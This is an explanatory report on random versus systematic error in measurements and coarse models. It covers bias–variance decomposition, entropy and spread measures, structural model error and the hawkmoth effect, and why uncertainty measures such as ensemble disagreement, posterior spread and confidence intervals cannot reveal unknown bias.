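# Systematic and random error in coarse models, and what uncertainty measures cannot show

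## What are random error and systematic error?

The difference between an estimate and the true value has two parts, random error and systematic error. Random error varies from one repetition to the next and averages towards zero. Systematic error keeps the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. The distinction comes from the science of measurement, but it also applies to a model's predictions. It matters for coarse models, which represent a system with fewer variables or larger units than the system has, because the detail they leave out can scatter their predictions or shift them all in the same direction.

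Two bathroom scales can show the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps many times onto each. Scale A's readings average 70 kg, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 2 kg. Scale B's readings average 73 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of A's are within 2 kg of the true weight. Only about 2 percent of B's are, because a reading that close would have to be below 72 kg, two standard deviations under B's average. But B looks like the better instrument to someone who does not know the true weight, because its readings are closer together. Three readings from B might be 73.1, 72.6 and 73.3 kg, while A's vary by several kilograms.

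A short derivation turns the comparison into a single number for each scale. Write x for a reading, m for the long-run average of the readings and t for the true weight. Then

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

The first bracket is the random error of that reading. The second is the systematic error, the same for every reading, and statisticians call it the bias. Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

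Now average over many readings. The middle term vanishes, because m − t is a fixed number and x − m averages zero by the definition of m. The average of (x − m)² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. So

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For scale A this comes to 0² + 2² = 4, and for scale B, 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. Scale B is more precise but worse overall, with a total more than twice scale A's.

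Repetition widens the gap. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n and leaves the bias alone, so after a hundred readings A's mean squared error is 0.04 and B's is 9.0025. In kilograms, A's typical error has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, and B's has gone from 3.04 to 3.00. (The tidy sum depends on squaring the errors. Other ways of scoring a miss, such as its plain size in kilograms, do not split so cleanly.)

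### What counts as a repetition

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". It defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. For example, a thermometer that reads 1 percent too far from zero has an error that varies predictably with temperature. The error is +0.2 degrees at 20 °C and −0.2 degrees at −20 °C, and it stays the same when the reading is repeated at either temperature.

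*Types of Measurement Error*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, applies the same distinction to dietary questionnaires. Repeating the measurements cannot reduce the systematic error. If people regularly leave snacks out of a food diary, they will leave them out in a second week too.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what counts as a replicate. Scale B's owner sees the same 3 kg offset every morning. The factory that made it may produce a thousand scales whose offsets vary around zero, and to the factory's statistician B's 3 kg is one draw from that scatter. ISO's international standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, distinguishes repeatability conditions, where all the influences on a measurement stay fixed, from reproducibility conditions, where some or all of them vary. The standard's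 statistical model gives each laboratory its own component of bias, which is constant for the laboratory's own staff but part of the scatter for anyone who compares laboratories. A fault in the measurement method itself is constant for both, because every laboratory shares it.

According to teaching material from Iowa State University, the border between random and systematic error depends largely on what people know, and nobody can observe a pattern in an error without some idea of the true value. For example, unexplained variation in a bathroom scale's readings might turn out to follow the room's temperature. Once the owner learns this, part of what looked random becomes predictable.

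### Precision, trueness and accuracy

Measurement scientists distinguish precision from trueness. Precision, in JCGM's entry *measurement precision*, is the closeness of agreement between replicate measurements, usually expressed as a standard deviation or variance. Trueness, in JCGM's entry *measurement trueness*, is the closeness of the average of an infinite number of replicates to a reference value. Scale B is more precise, and scale A is truer. "Trueness" is a fairly recent term. According to ISO, statisticians had long used "bias", but members of some professions, including doctors and lawyers, objected to it, so the standard's drafters invented a word that expresses the same idea positively.

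"Accuracy" is more troublesome because it has two senses. It once meant what "trueness" now means, but many people took it to mean the total displacement of a result from the reference value, including both random and systematic effects, and ISO now uses it that way. Instruments can rank differently under the two senses. For example, a third scale, C, gives readings that average 71 kg with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. Scale A is more accurate than C in the older sense because its average is exactly right, but C is more accurate in the combined sense because its mean squared error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, well below A's 4.

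A 2016 annotation to JCGM's entry *measurement accuracy* warns about the shifting usage and adds that there is no established method for quantifying accuracy. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition put to a vote between April and July 2026, defines error, accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, with true values as a special case. The change accommodates people who doubt that a "true value" can ever be used in practice.

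### Variance and entropy

Precision can be calculated from the readings themselves because their scatter is visible. A spread measure is any number computed from how widely predictions are scattered. The two most common are variance and entropy.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a scale shows 72.5 and 73.5 equally often, the mean is 73 and the variance is ½(0.5²) + ½(0.5²) = 0.25.

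The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so an outcome that is certain has no surprise and a rare one has a lot. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it is low when the distribution is concentrated. A forecast of 90 percent rain and 10 percent dry has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits, while a forecast of 50 percent each has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

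Variance and entropy do not always increase together. A scale that shows 50 or 90 kg with equal frequency has the same entropy, 1 bit, as one that shows 72.5 or 73.5 kg with equal frequency, but its variance is 400 kg² instead of 0.25 kg². Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, while variance also depends on how far apart they are, and neither calculation uses the true weight.

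### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much recent work, especially in machine learning, divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that people attribute to chance in the system, such as which way a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that they attribute to lack of knowledge about the system, such as whether the coin is fair. These terms are not equivalent to random and systematic error, respectively.

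Random error can come from lack of knowledge. The average of five readings from scale A will differ from the average of the next five, but this scatter would mostly disappear if each average used five hundred readings. Uncertainty that more data would remove is usually classed as epistemic.

The other mismatch is more serious. A systematic error is plainly a lack of knowledge: the owner of scale B does not know about the 3 kg. But most measures of epistemic uncertainty record only scatter. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review from a machine-learning conference, sets out a widely used formula from Depeweg and colleagues. It starts from an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions someone compares or averages, and splits the entropy of the averaged prediction in two:

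total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between them

The first term on the right stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the second for epistemic. Suppose one model gives a 0 percent chance of rain and another gives 100 percent. The averaged forecast is 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit counts as epistemic, which seems right. Now suppose both models give a 90 percent chance, but it rains on half of such days. The total is 0.47 bits and each model's own entropy is also 0.47 bits, so the epistemic term, which is meant to measure ignorance, is zero even though both models are wrong by 40 percentage points.

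When a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, some error remains even with unlimited data, and researchers disagree about whether to call it aleatoric or epistemic. According to ICLR Blogposts, some authors call this error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it as long as the model stays a straight line. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that a modeller could choose a richer class of model, which would make the error epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering, think the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller means to reduce. Their view fits the practical evidence fairly well. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that output both kinds of uncertainty and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two, so in practice the supposedly separate numbers rise and fall almost together.

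Some definitions of epistemic uncertainty do include systematic error. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) describes it, broadly, as the discrepancy between the true probability and the estimated one. For the two rain models that discrepancy is 0.4, however well they agree. The same paper discusses a 2021 proposal to equate epistemic uncertainty with excess loss, which is how much worse a forecast scores than the best possible forecast. If the score is average surprise and it rains on half the days, a 90 percent forecast scores 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 ≈ 1.74 bits. The best possible forecast scores 1 bit, so the excess is 0.74 bits. This measure detects the error only because the calculation uses how often it actually rained.

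*Position* (2025) argues that existing methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, because bias is as central to that uncertainty as variance is. Part of its argument is that regularisation, which keeps a neural network from fitting its training data too closely, introduces its own bias. This bias can badly distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could in principle represent the true relationship.

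### Known and unknown systematic errors

The harm a systematic error does depends on what people know about it. The simplest case is an error that someone has measured. If the owner of scale B puts exactly 70 kg of reference weights on it and gets an average reading of 73 kg, they can subtract 3 kg from every reading. The mean squared error then drops from 9.25 to 0.25, which makes B by far the better scale.

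More often, people know the source of an error but are unsure of its size. Suppose the reference weights are slightly uncertain, so the owner knows the offset only as 3 kg with a standard deviation of 0.4 kg. The owner should still subtract 3 kg, but the uncertainty in the correction adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the expected squared error, for a total of 0.41. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), particle physicists correct their results for known biases and include the uncertainties of the corrections in the total uncertainty. They usually also allow for errors in the assumptions that connect the calibration to the measurement they care about. If someone knows of an offset but doesn't correct for it, a common rule is to report the square root of the variance plus the squared offset. For scale B, that is √(0.25 + 9), or about 3.04 kg. *About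 not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) traces this rule to expected squared loss.

Physicists have used "systematic error" to mean two different things. Bevington defined it as "reproducible inaccuracy introduced by faulty equipment, calibration, or technique", whereas Orear used it for the uncertainty in the estimate of a systematic effect. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) classes errors in Bevington's sense as mistakes and those in Orear's sense as uncertainties, and *Systematic Errors* adds that the mistakes come from neglecting an effect altogether. A "systematic error" of ±0.4 in a physics paper therefore normally covers sources that the physicists thought of, and cannot cover any they missed.

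Unknown systematic errors are those whose source nobody working with the instrument or model has identified, and they are the main subject of this report. In a model, the source is often an omission. *Conceptual Tools for Handling Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter for engineers, describes model-form error as systematically wrong prediction that neither uncertain parameter values nor natural variability can fully explain. Leaving out an important variable can cause it. The chapter also gives an example of how systematic errors are discovered. In a set of published measurements on aluminium plates, the thickest plates appeared markedly less stiff than the others, although engineers generally assume that stiffness does not depend on thickness. The original publication attributes the difference to the laboratory's use of a different technique for the thickest plates. If the laboratory had used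 that technique for all the plates, the data would have had no gap to prompt anyone to look for an error.

Systematic errors can go unnoticed even in large scientific projects. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider at CERN, local railway traffic affected measurements of the Z boson's mass, which nobody had anticipated. *Not Normal* (2016) cites this as an "unknown unknown" and notes that consistency checks may reveal such effects, but that small ones will probably escape notice if they shift a result by no more than its expected uncertainty. If Scale A had an offset of 0.3 kg, nobody could detect it from single readings that scatter by 2 kg. Averaging two hundred readings would reduce the random error of the average to about 0.14 kg, but detecting the offset would still require a known weight or a second scale.

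## When does leaving out detail cause scatter, and when does it cause bias?

Building a coarse model, such as one of wheat yields across a country, usually takes four steps. The modeller first chooses the units, perhaps counties rather than fields. They then average within each unit, so a county with a wet valley and a dry plateau gets a single rainfall figure. Next, they drop variables that are hard to measure or seem unimportant, such as soil depth. Finally, they fit a relationship between the remaining variables, for example by finding the line that best relates county rainfall to county yield.

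Whether omitted detail causes scatter or bias depends on how the system responds to that detail and on what people want to predict.

### Scatter that more data cannot remove

Suppose a pond holds 400 fish that never breed, die or change weight. The owner weighs every fish and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 g and a standard deviation of 80 g. The model's prediction for any particular fish is still about 500 g, give or take 80 g, and the owner can't narrow that range by weighing more fish because all 400 have been weighed.

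A smaller uncertainty about the mean also remains. The usual formula gives the mean a standard error of 80/√400 = 4 g, even though the owner can calculate the average of these 400 fish exactly. The 4 g figure makes sense only as uncertainty about something beyond the pond, such as the process that produced these fish and could produce others.

With the list of weights, the owner doesn't need the model for questions about individual fish. The list leaves nothing uncertain, and the 80 g comes only from using a bell curve instead. The model is still useful because it compresses the data. Its two numbers replace 400 and are enough to predict that a net of 50 fish will weigh about 25 kg, give or take roughly half a kilogram. In most systems nobody could make the full list anyway. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and an engineer who wants to know whether a sealed tank will burst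 needs the pressure, which summarizes what the molecules do.

Compressing data into a mean and standard deviation can bias some predictions without harming others. Suppose the pond contains two species, with 200 fish of about 420 g and 200 of about 580 g. The mean is still 500 g and the standard deviation is still about 80 g, so the owner fits the same bell curve and predicts the total weight of a net of 50 fish as well as before. But the curve puts about 11 percent of the fish above 600 g, so a buyer who wants only fish that large would expect about 42 of them and find none. A bell curve has one peak whatever its mean and standard deviation, so it cannot reproduce the two groups. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data.

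### Averages and curved responses

Suppose an input x varies within a unit, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the coarse model replaces it with 10 throughout the unit.

If the response is 2x, the model predicts 20, which is also the true average response. Individual responses vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 6. The model leaves out this variation, but the errors above and below 20 cancel out, so the omission causes scatter but no bias.

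If the response is x², the model predicts 10² = 100. To find the true average, write x = 10 + d, where d is the deviation from the mean. Then

x² = 100 + 20d + d²

The middle term averages zero because positive and negative deviations cancel. The last term is a square, so its values are never negative and cannot cancel. Their average is the variance, 9. The true average response is therefore 109.

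The simplest input of this kind is 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The squares, 49 and 169, average 109. The coarse prediction of 100 is 51 too high in one case and 69 too low in the other, so a person who checked a few cases would see large misses in both directions and could easily overlook the average gap of 9. The random error in the average response is about 6 after 100 observations and about 2 after 1,000, by which point the gap is clear. Collecting more data doesn't close the gap, because the observed average settles at 109 while the prediction stays at 100.

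The general result is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. If a response curves upwards, its average is at least as large as the response to the average input. If it curves downwards, the inequality reverses. For moderate variation the size of the gap is roughly

½ × second derivative of the response × variance of the input

The second derivative of 2x is zero, so there is no gap. For x² it is 2, so the gap is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9.

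The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. At a site where the wind blows at 7 metres per second half the time and 13 the other half, the average speed is 10, but the average of the cubes is 1,270 rather than 1,000. Calculating the power from the average speed gives a figure about a fifth too low, and the same method underestimates the power at every site with variable wind. Averaging could cause the opposite error for wheat. If extra rain helps a dry field more than a wet one, the yield curve bends downwards, and a model that uses a county's average rainfall predicts too much wheat. Some responses bend upwards in one range and downwards in another, so the errors from different units may partly cancel.

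A gap can also arise when the response is a straight line in each of two variables but depends on their product. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two variables move together. If x and y both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 4.5. The average product is then 104.5, but a model that multiplies the averages gives 100.

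### Omissions that act in one direction

Dropping a variable has similar effects. Suppose a bus company predicts journey times from the distance and its drivers' average speed. By ignoring the differences between drivers, it adds scatter, because some are faster than average and others slower. By ignoring the time that passengers take to board, it makes its predictions too short, because boarding can only add time. If boarding adds 4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, this one omission causes a bias of 4 minutes and also some extra scatter. (A constant fitted to past journeys would absorb the 4 minutes, but only while passengers kept boarding in similar numbers.)

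Sometimes a model lacks a whole process. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), give viscosity and the chemistry behind the ozone hole as examples. In the standard theory of flow without viscosity, which is a fluid's internal friction, a ball moving steadily through water meets no drag, so the predicted drag is too low for every ball at every speed. In the early 1980s, models of the ozone layer lacked the reactions on polar cloud particles that turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. They predicted far too little ozone loss over Antarctica, and a finer grid would not have added the missing reactions.

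### Small errors in nonlinear equations

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that even a tiny error in a model's equations can ruin a forecast if the model is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. They use the term *structural model error* for a relevant difference between a model's equations and those of the real system. It is a form of misspecification because no choice of parameter values removes it.

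Their example is another fish pond, but here the fish breed quickly and the question is how crowded the pond will be. Let r be the density of fish as a share of the maximum the pond can hold. A fictional apprentice predicts the next week's value with

next r = 4r(1 − r)

while the pond really follows

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Over a single week, the two formulas' results never differ by more than 0.005, but the difference grows. If both start at exactly 0.3, the apprentice's formula gives 0.840 after one week and the true one gives 0.837. After eight weeks, the values are 0.448 and 0.345.

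The pond is also chaotic, so small differences in the starting point grow too. The standard way to deal with this butterfly effect is to run the model from many slightly different starting points and turn the results into probabilities. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* that this method can handle uncertainty about the starting point but does not help with structural error.

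Frigg and colleagues tested the method on the pond by running 1,024 starting points through both formulas and sorting the results into 32 bins. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. By then, the apprentice gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and low ones to those that did. They then repeated the test with 2,048 different sets of starting points. The apprentice's eight-week probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of these runs, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first run.

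Even the four-week probabilities, which looked close, were bad enough to bankrupt a casino. In the story, the apprentice uses them to set the odds for bets on the pond. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know nothing that the casino does not. Each bets a tenth of their money on every outcome whose probability the apprentice puts within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and two had gone bust. When the researchers gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game 2,048 times, most casinos failed within a few rounds and none lasted beyond about 40.

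Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson introduced by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a modeller can be arbitrarily close to the correct equations and still not be close in the results.

These errors are hard to classify as scatter or bias because the apprentice makes the same mistake every time from a given starting point, but may err in the opposite direction from another. Frigg and colleagues found that the two sets of probabilities became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both approached the pond's long-run pattern. An ecologist who cared only about that pattern might lose little by using the wrong formula. The researchers warn that this will not hold in general, partly because a system such as the climate may not have a fixed long-run pattern.

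Researchers disagree about how far the example generalises. Frigg and colleagues base their case on structural stability, the property that a small change to a system's equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have shown that this property is typical of smooth flows on two-dimensional surfaces but not of systems with more dimensions. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model should have to argue that the model is stable. They admit that they have only a plausibility argument that instability leads to misleading probabilities, and that they know of no rigorous proof. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, broadly defends the relevance of structural stability but notes that the mathematics does not rule out stable classes of climate models.

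Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg reply that a lack of structural stability does not imply large errors. It shows only that a small change to the equations can make a large difference, not that it will. They also argue that the pond is an atypical example and that the largest one-week difference is a poor measure of how close two models are. In their view, people should judge each model on evidence about it. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail and that structural error limits in principle how far an unstable model can provide probabilities suitable for making decisions.

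Dethier (2021) argues in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* that the analogy with chaos distracts both sides from what matters, the precision and time frame people need. The solar system is chaotic, but a small difference takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict the planets' positions a century from now very precisely. In the apprentice's formula, small differences roughly double every week. Seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64, most of the range from an empty pond to a full one, so it is not surprising that the forecasts failed by the eighth week.

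Dethier proposes checking whether a conclusion survives small changes to its assumptions that the evidence doesn't rule out. The history of gravity provides an example that doesn't involve chaos. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. If the Sun is at the centre of the ellipse instead, the pull must grow in proportion to the distance. Astronomers with seventeenth-century instruments could hardly tell the two arrangements apart for nearly circular orbits, so the shape of the orbit was poor evidence for the inverse-square law.

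Dethier's question is probably more useful to a working modeller, who can often try a few changed assumptions but can rarely prove a theorem about stability. The pond example does show that nearly correct equations do not guarantee nearly correct probabilities. As Lam observes, both sides accept that structural error can be a real worry and disagree mainly about how widely it applies.

### Do finer models cure bias?

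A finer model can reduce or remove a bias that came from coarseness. If splitting a unit in two reduces the within-unit variance from 9 to 1, the gap for the response x² also falls from 9 to 1. The bus company can remove the 4-minute bias by adding boarding times to its model. But according to Lam, more processes or more computing power would not easily overcome limits that come from structural instability. Extra detail can also make a model worse if two errors had been cancelling. If one omission makes predictions 5 units too high and another makes them 4 units too low, the predictions end up 1 unit too high. Repairing only the first omission leaves them 4 units too low.

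Extra detail also tends to widen the spread of a model's output. Suppose a coarse model's output is x, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and a finer version multiplies x by a new factor y, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If x and y are independent, the variance of the output rises from 9 to 13.36, and the standard deviation from 3 to about 3.7. Of the new variance, 9 comes from x alone, 4 from y alone and 0.36 from their interaction. The coarse model had a narrower spread only because it treated y as exactly 1.

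Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied this effect on a large scale in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*. They gave each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, ran the models many times and divided up the variance of the output in the same way. They measured each model's "effective dimensions" with two numbers. One is the number of influential parameters, which are those that each account for more than 5 percent of the variance when their interactions are included. The other is how many parameters must be allowed to interact at once to explain at least 99 percent of the variance. In the example with x and y, both numbers are 2, because both parameters are influential and their separate effects explain only 97 percent of the variance.

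The researchers generated more than two million artificial models from 13 basic types of curve, with different numbers of parameters and interactions. Uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation relative to the mean, tended to rise as models gained parameters and higher-order interactions. It also rose when they added interactions but kept the number of parameters at 15. But extra parameters did not always increase uncertainty when the interactions stayed simple, and some models with different effective dimensions had the same output variance.

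Puy and colleagues found a similar pattern in applied models. One simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste store, passing through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock, and reaching people's drinking water. The number of influential parameters rose from one at the waste to six at the last stage, and the largest jump in uncertainty came between the buffer and the rock. They therefore suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer rather than the dose that people receive. They also compared three models of the spread of COVID-19. Uncertainty generally increased with detail, although adding a basic vaccination component to the simplest model made little difference.

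All of these results concern spread. Puy and colleagues chose to study models for which nobody has data to check the output, so they could not assess bias. A University of Bergen press article about the research, *Number-crunching maths models may give policy makers major headache*, says the more complex models tend to give "more inaccurate results", but that does not follow from a wider spread. In the example with x and y, suppose y really averages 1.3, so the true average output is 13. The coarse and finer models are then both 3 too low on average, and the finer one has a wider spread. If the modeller corrects the average of y to 1.3, the bias disappears and the spread becomes wider still.

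One of the study's applied cases, an irrigation model, shows how a narrow spread can come from ignoring a possible bias. To estimate how much water a crop needs, modellers first calculate how much water a reference crop such as grass loses to the air. About 50 equations exist for this step, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues let the computer choose between those two at random, the number of influential parameters increased by at most one, but the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone. A modeller who uses only one of them gets a narrower range of estimates, but if that equation gives too high a figure for the local climate, all of those estimates will tend to be too high.

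## Why can entropy and spread not reveal a systematic error?

Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance of rain on a certain kind of day. The forecast is right if it rains on 90 percent of those days and wrong if it rains on only 10 percent of them. The forecast's entropy is 0.47 bits in either case, because entropy depends only on the forecast probabilities, so nobody can use it to tell whether the forecast is right.

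The same argument applies to every spread measure. Here p stands for the true probabilities of the outcomes and q for the probabilities that the model gives them. A variance or an entropy calculated from the model's output depends only on q, so it is the same in any two worlds that have the same q, even if p differs. A cleverer formula would not change this, and neither would an ensemble, which provides several versions of q but still not p.

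Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make a related distinction between sharpness and calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is and depends only on the forecast, while calibration is the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations.

The argument works only if q is the same in both worlds. A model fitted to accurate rainfall records would give a different forecast in the second world, where much less rain fell. But the records could be identical if the rain gauge in the second world stood under a leaking gutter. The forecasts could also be identical if the modeller had fixed the equations in advance or fitted them to data from somewhere else.

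### How a forecast's score depends on the truth

Entropy is useful for predicting how well a forecast will score if its probabilities are right. A common score is the log loss, which is the surprise of the outcome that occurs. When the forecast is a 90 percent chance of rain, the loss is 0.15 bits on a rainy day and 3.32 bits on a dry day. If it rains on 90 percent of days, the average loss equals the entropy, 0.47 bits. If it rains on 10 percent of days, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 3.32 ≈ 3.0 bits, more than six times the entropy.

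The general formula for the expected log loss is −Σ p log₂ q, where Σ means a sum over the possible outcomes. This quantity is also known as the cross-entropy. Because log₂ q = log₂ p − log₂(p/q), it splits into two parts:

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the truth. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. So

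expected log loss = entropy of the truth + divergence from truth to forecast

When it rains on 10 percent of days, the entropy of the truth is 0.47 bits and the divergence is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.54 bits, for a total loss of 3.0 bits. Calculating either part requires knowing p. The forecast's own entropy does not appear in the formula. To use it as an estimate of the loss, a forecaster has to assume that p equals q, which means assuming the forecast has no error.

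The forecast's entropy can also be higher than the loss. A 60 percent forecast of rain has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but if it rains on 90 percent of days, the average loss is only 0.80 bits.

Other scores have the same structure. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the scores that give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Each of them has its own version of entropy and divergence, and the expected score is the sum of the two. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If p and q are now the true and forecast chances of rain, the expected Brier score is

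p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A constant 90 percent forecast of rain has an average Brier score of 0.09 if it rains on 90 percent of days and 0.73 if it rains on 10 percent (lower is better). For a forecast probability q and an actual frequency of rain p, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the square of the forecast's bias, which also cannot be calculated without knowing p.

### Shifting a distribution sideways

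When a model predicts a quantity such as a weight, a systematic error may shift the whole distribution without changing its shape. If every prediction rises by c, the mean also rises by c, so each prediction is as far from the mean as before and the variance stays the same.

The entropy does not change either. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, statisticians use differential entropy, which is −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx, where f is the height of the probability curve. After a shift of c, the height at x is f(x − c). Substituting u = x − c turns the new integral back into the old one.

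The differential entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation s is ½ log₂(2πe s²), which does not depend on the mean. Bathroom scale B's readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, so their entropy is 1.05 bits whether they average 70, 73 or 400 kg. Scale A's readings are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2 kg, so their entropy is 3.05 bits. Judged by entropy, scale B looks better by 2 bits, even though its readings are off by 3 kg on average.

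Some systematic errors change the spread. If a fault made scale B multiply every reading by 1.1, the standard deviation of its readings would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 kg. But the owner would notice the change only if they knew that the standard deviation should be 0.5 kg.

If the variance is accurate, it does provide a lower limit on mean squared error, which is bias² plus variance. *Position* recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty similarly, as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and assessing bias separately.

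### Why more data can make matters worse

Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 and a fixed bias of 2. The table shows what happens when someone averages the readings and calculates the usual 95 percent confidence interval without knowing about the bias.

| Readings | Standard error | Bias, in standard errors | Typical total error | Intervals that contain the true value |
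|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 2.83 | 83% |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.06 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.00 | almost none |

Increasing the number of readings from 25 to 10,000 reduces the estimate's typical error from 2.83 to 2.00, but it reduces the standard error much more, from 2 to 0.1. The standard error is therefore a much better guide to the typical error with 25 readings than with 10,000, even though the estimate is worse.

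Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Meng derives an exact formula for the error of a survey average:

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and r is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they respond. If people on both sides of a question are equally likely to respond, r is close to zero.

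A very small correlation can cause a large error. Suppose 1 percent of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, answer a survey about an evenly divided election, and r is 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual standard error for a sample of that size is 0.033 percentage points, so the estimate is about 76 standard errors from the truth. A simple random sample of about 400 people would have the same typical error. A correlation of this size is realistic. Meng estimates an r of about −0.005 for people who planned to vote for Donald Trump, based on surveys about the 2016 election.

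Nobody can estimate the correlation r from the sample alone, because it depends on how respondents differ from everyone else and the sample contains only respondents. Two countries whose non-respondents hold opposite views could produce the same survey data. As Meng points out, anyone who could estimate r from the sample could put it into the formula and calculate the survey's error.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found a large error of this kind in 2021. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May. Its sampling error was only about a tenth of a point. In April, the survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. A survey by Axios and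 Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per round, was about 4 points too high by mid-May, but its 95 percent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar case in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14.

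*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the view that the paradox comes entirely from error bars that count only sampling error when they should count total error. That view is correct, but the pollster would have to know the bias to calculate the total error.

### Bayesian models and the nearest wrong answer

A Bayesian model starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, then uses data to update these to posterior probabilities. The posterior divides probability only among the hypotheses in the set, so its spread does not measure the chance that all of them are wrong.

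A model of a fair coin has two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time or 60 percent. Each starts with a probability of one half. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, the 60 percent hypothesis has a posterior probability of 66 percent. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it has 99.9 percent. Entropy has fallen from 1 bit before any tosses to about 0.01 bits, which suggests very little uncertainty, although neither hypothesis is true.

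The update depends on how much better one hypothesis fits than the other. The 60 percent hypothesis diverges from the truth by 0.029 bits per toss and the 30 percent one by 0.126. Each toss therefore adds, on average, about 0.096 bits of evidence for 60 percent over 30, or nearly 10 bits after 100 tosses. The better hypothesis's own error of 0.029 bits cancels out of the comparison. A person who compared the model's predictions with the tosses would eventually notice that 60 percent was too high, but the posterior's spread would not show it.

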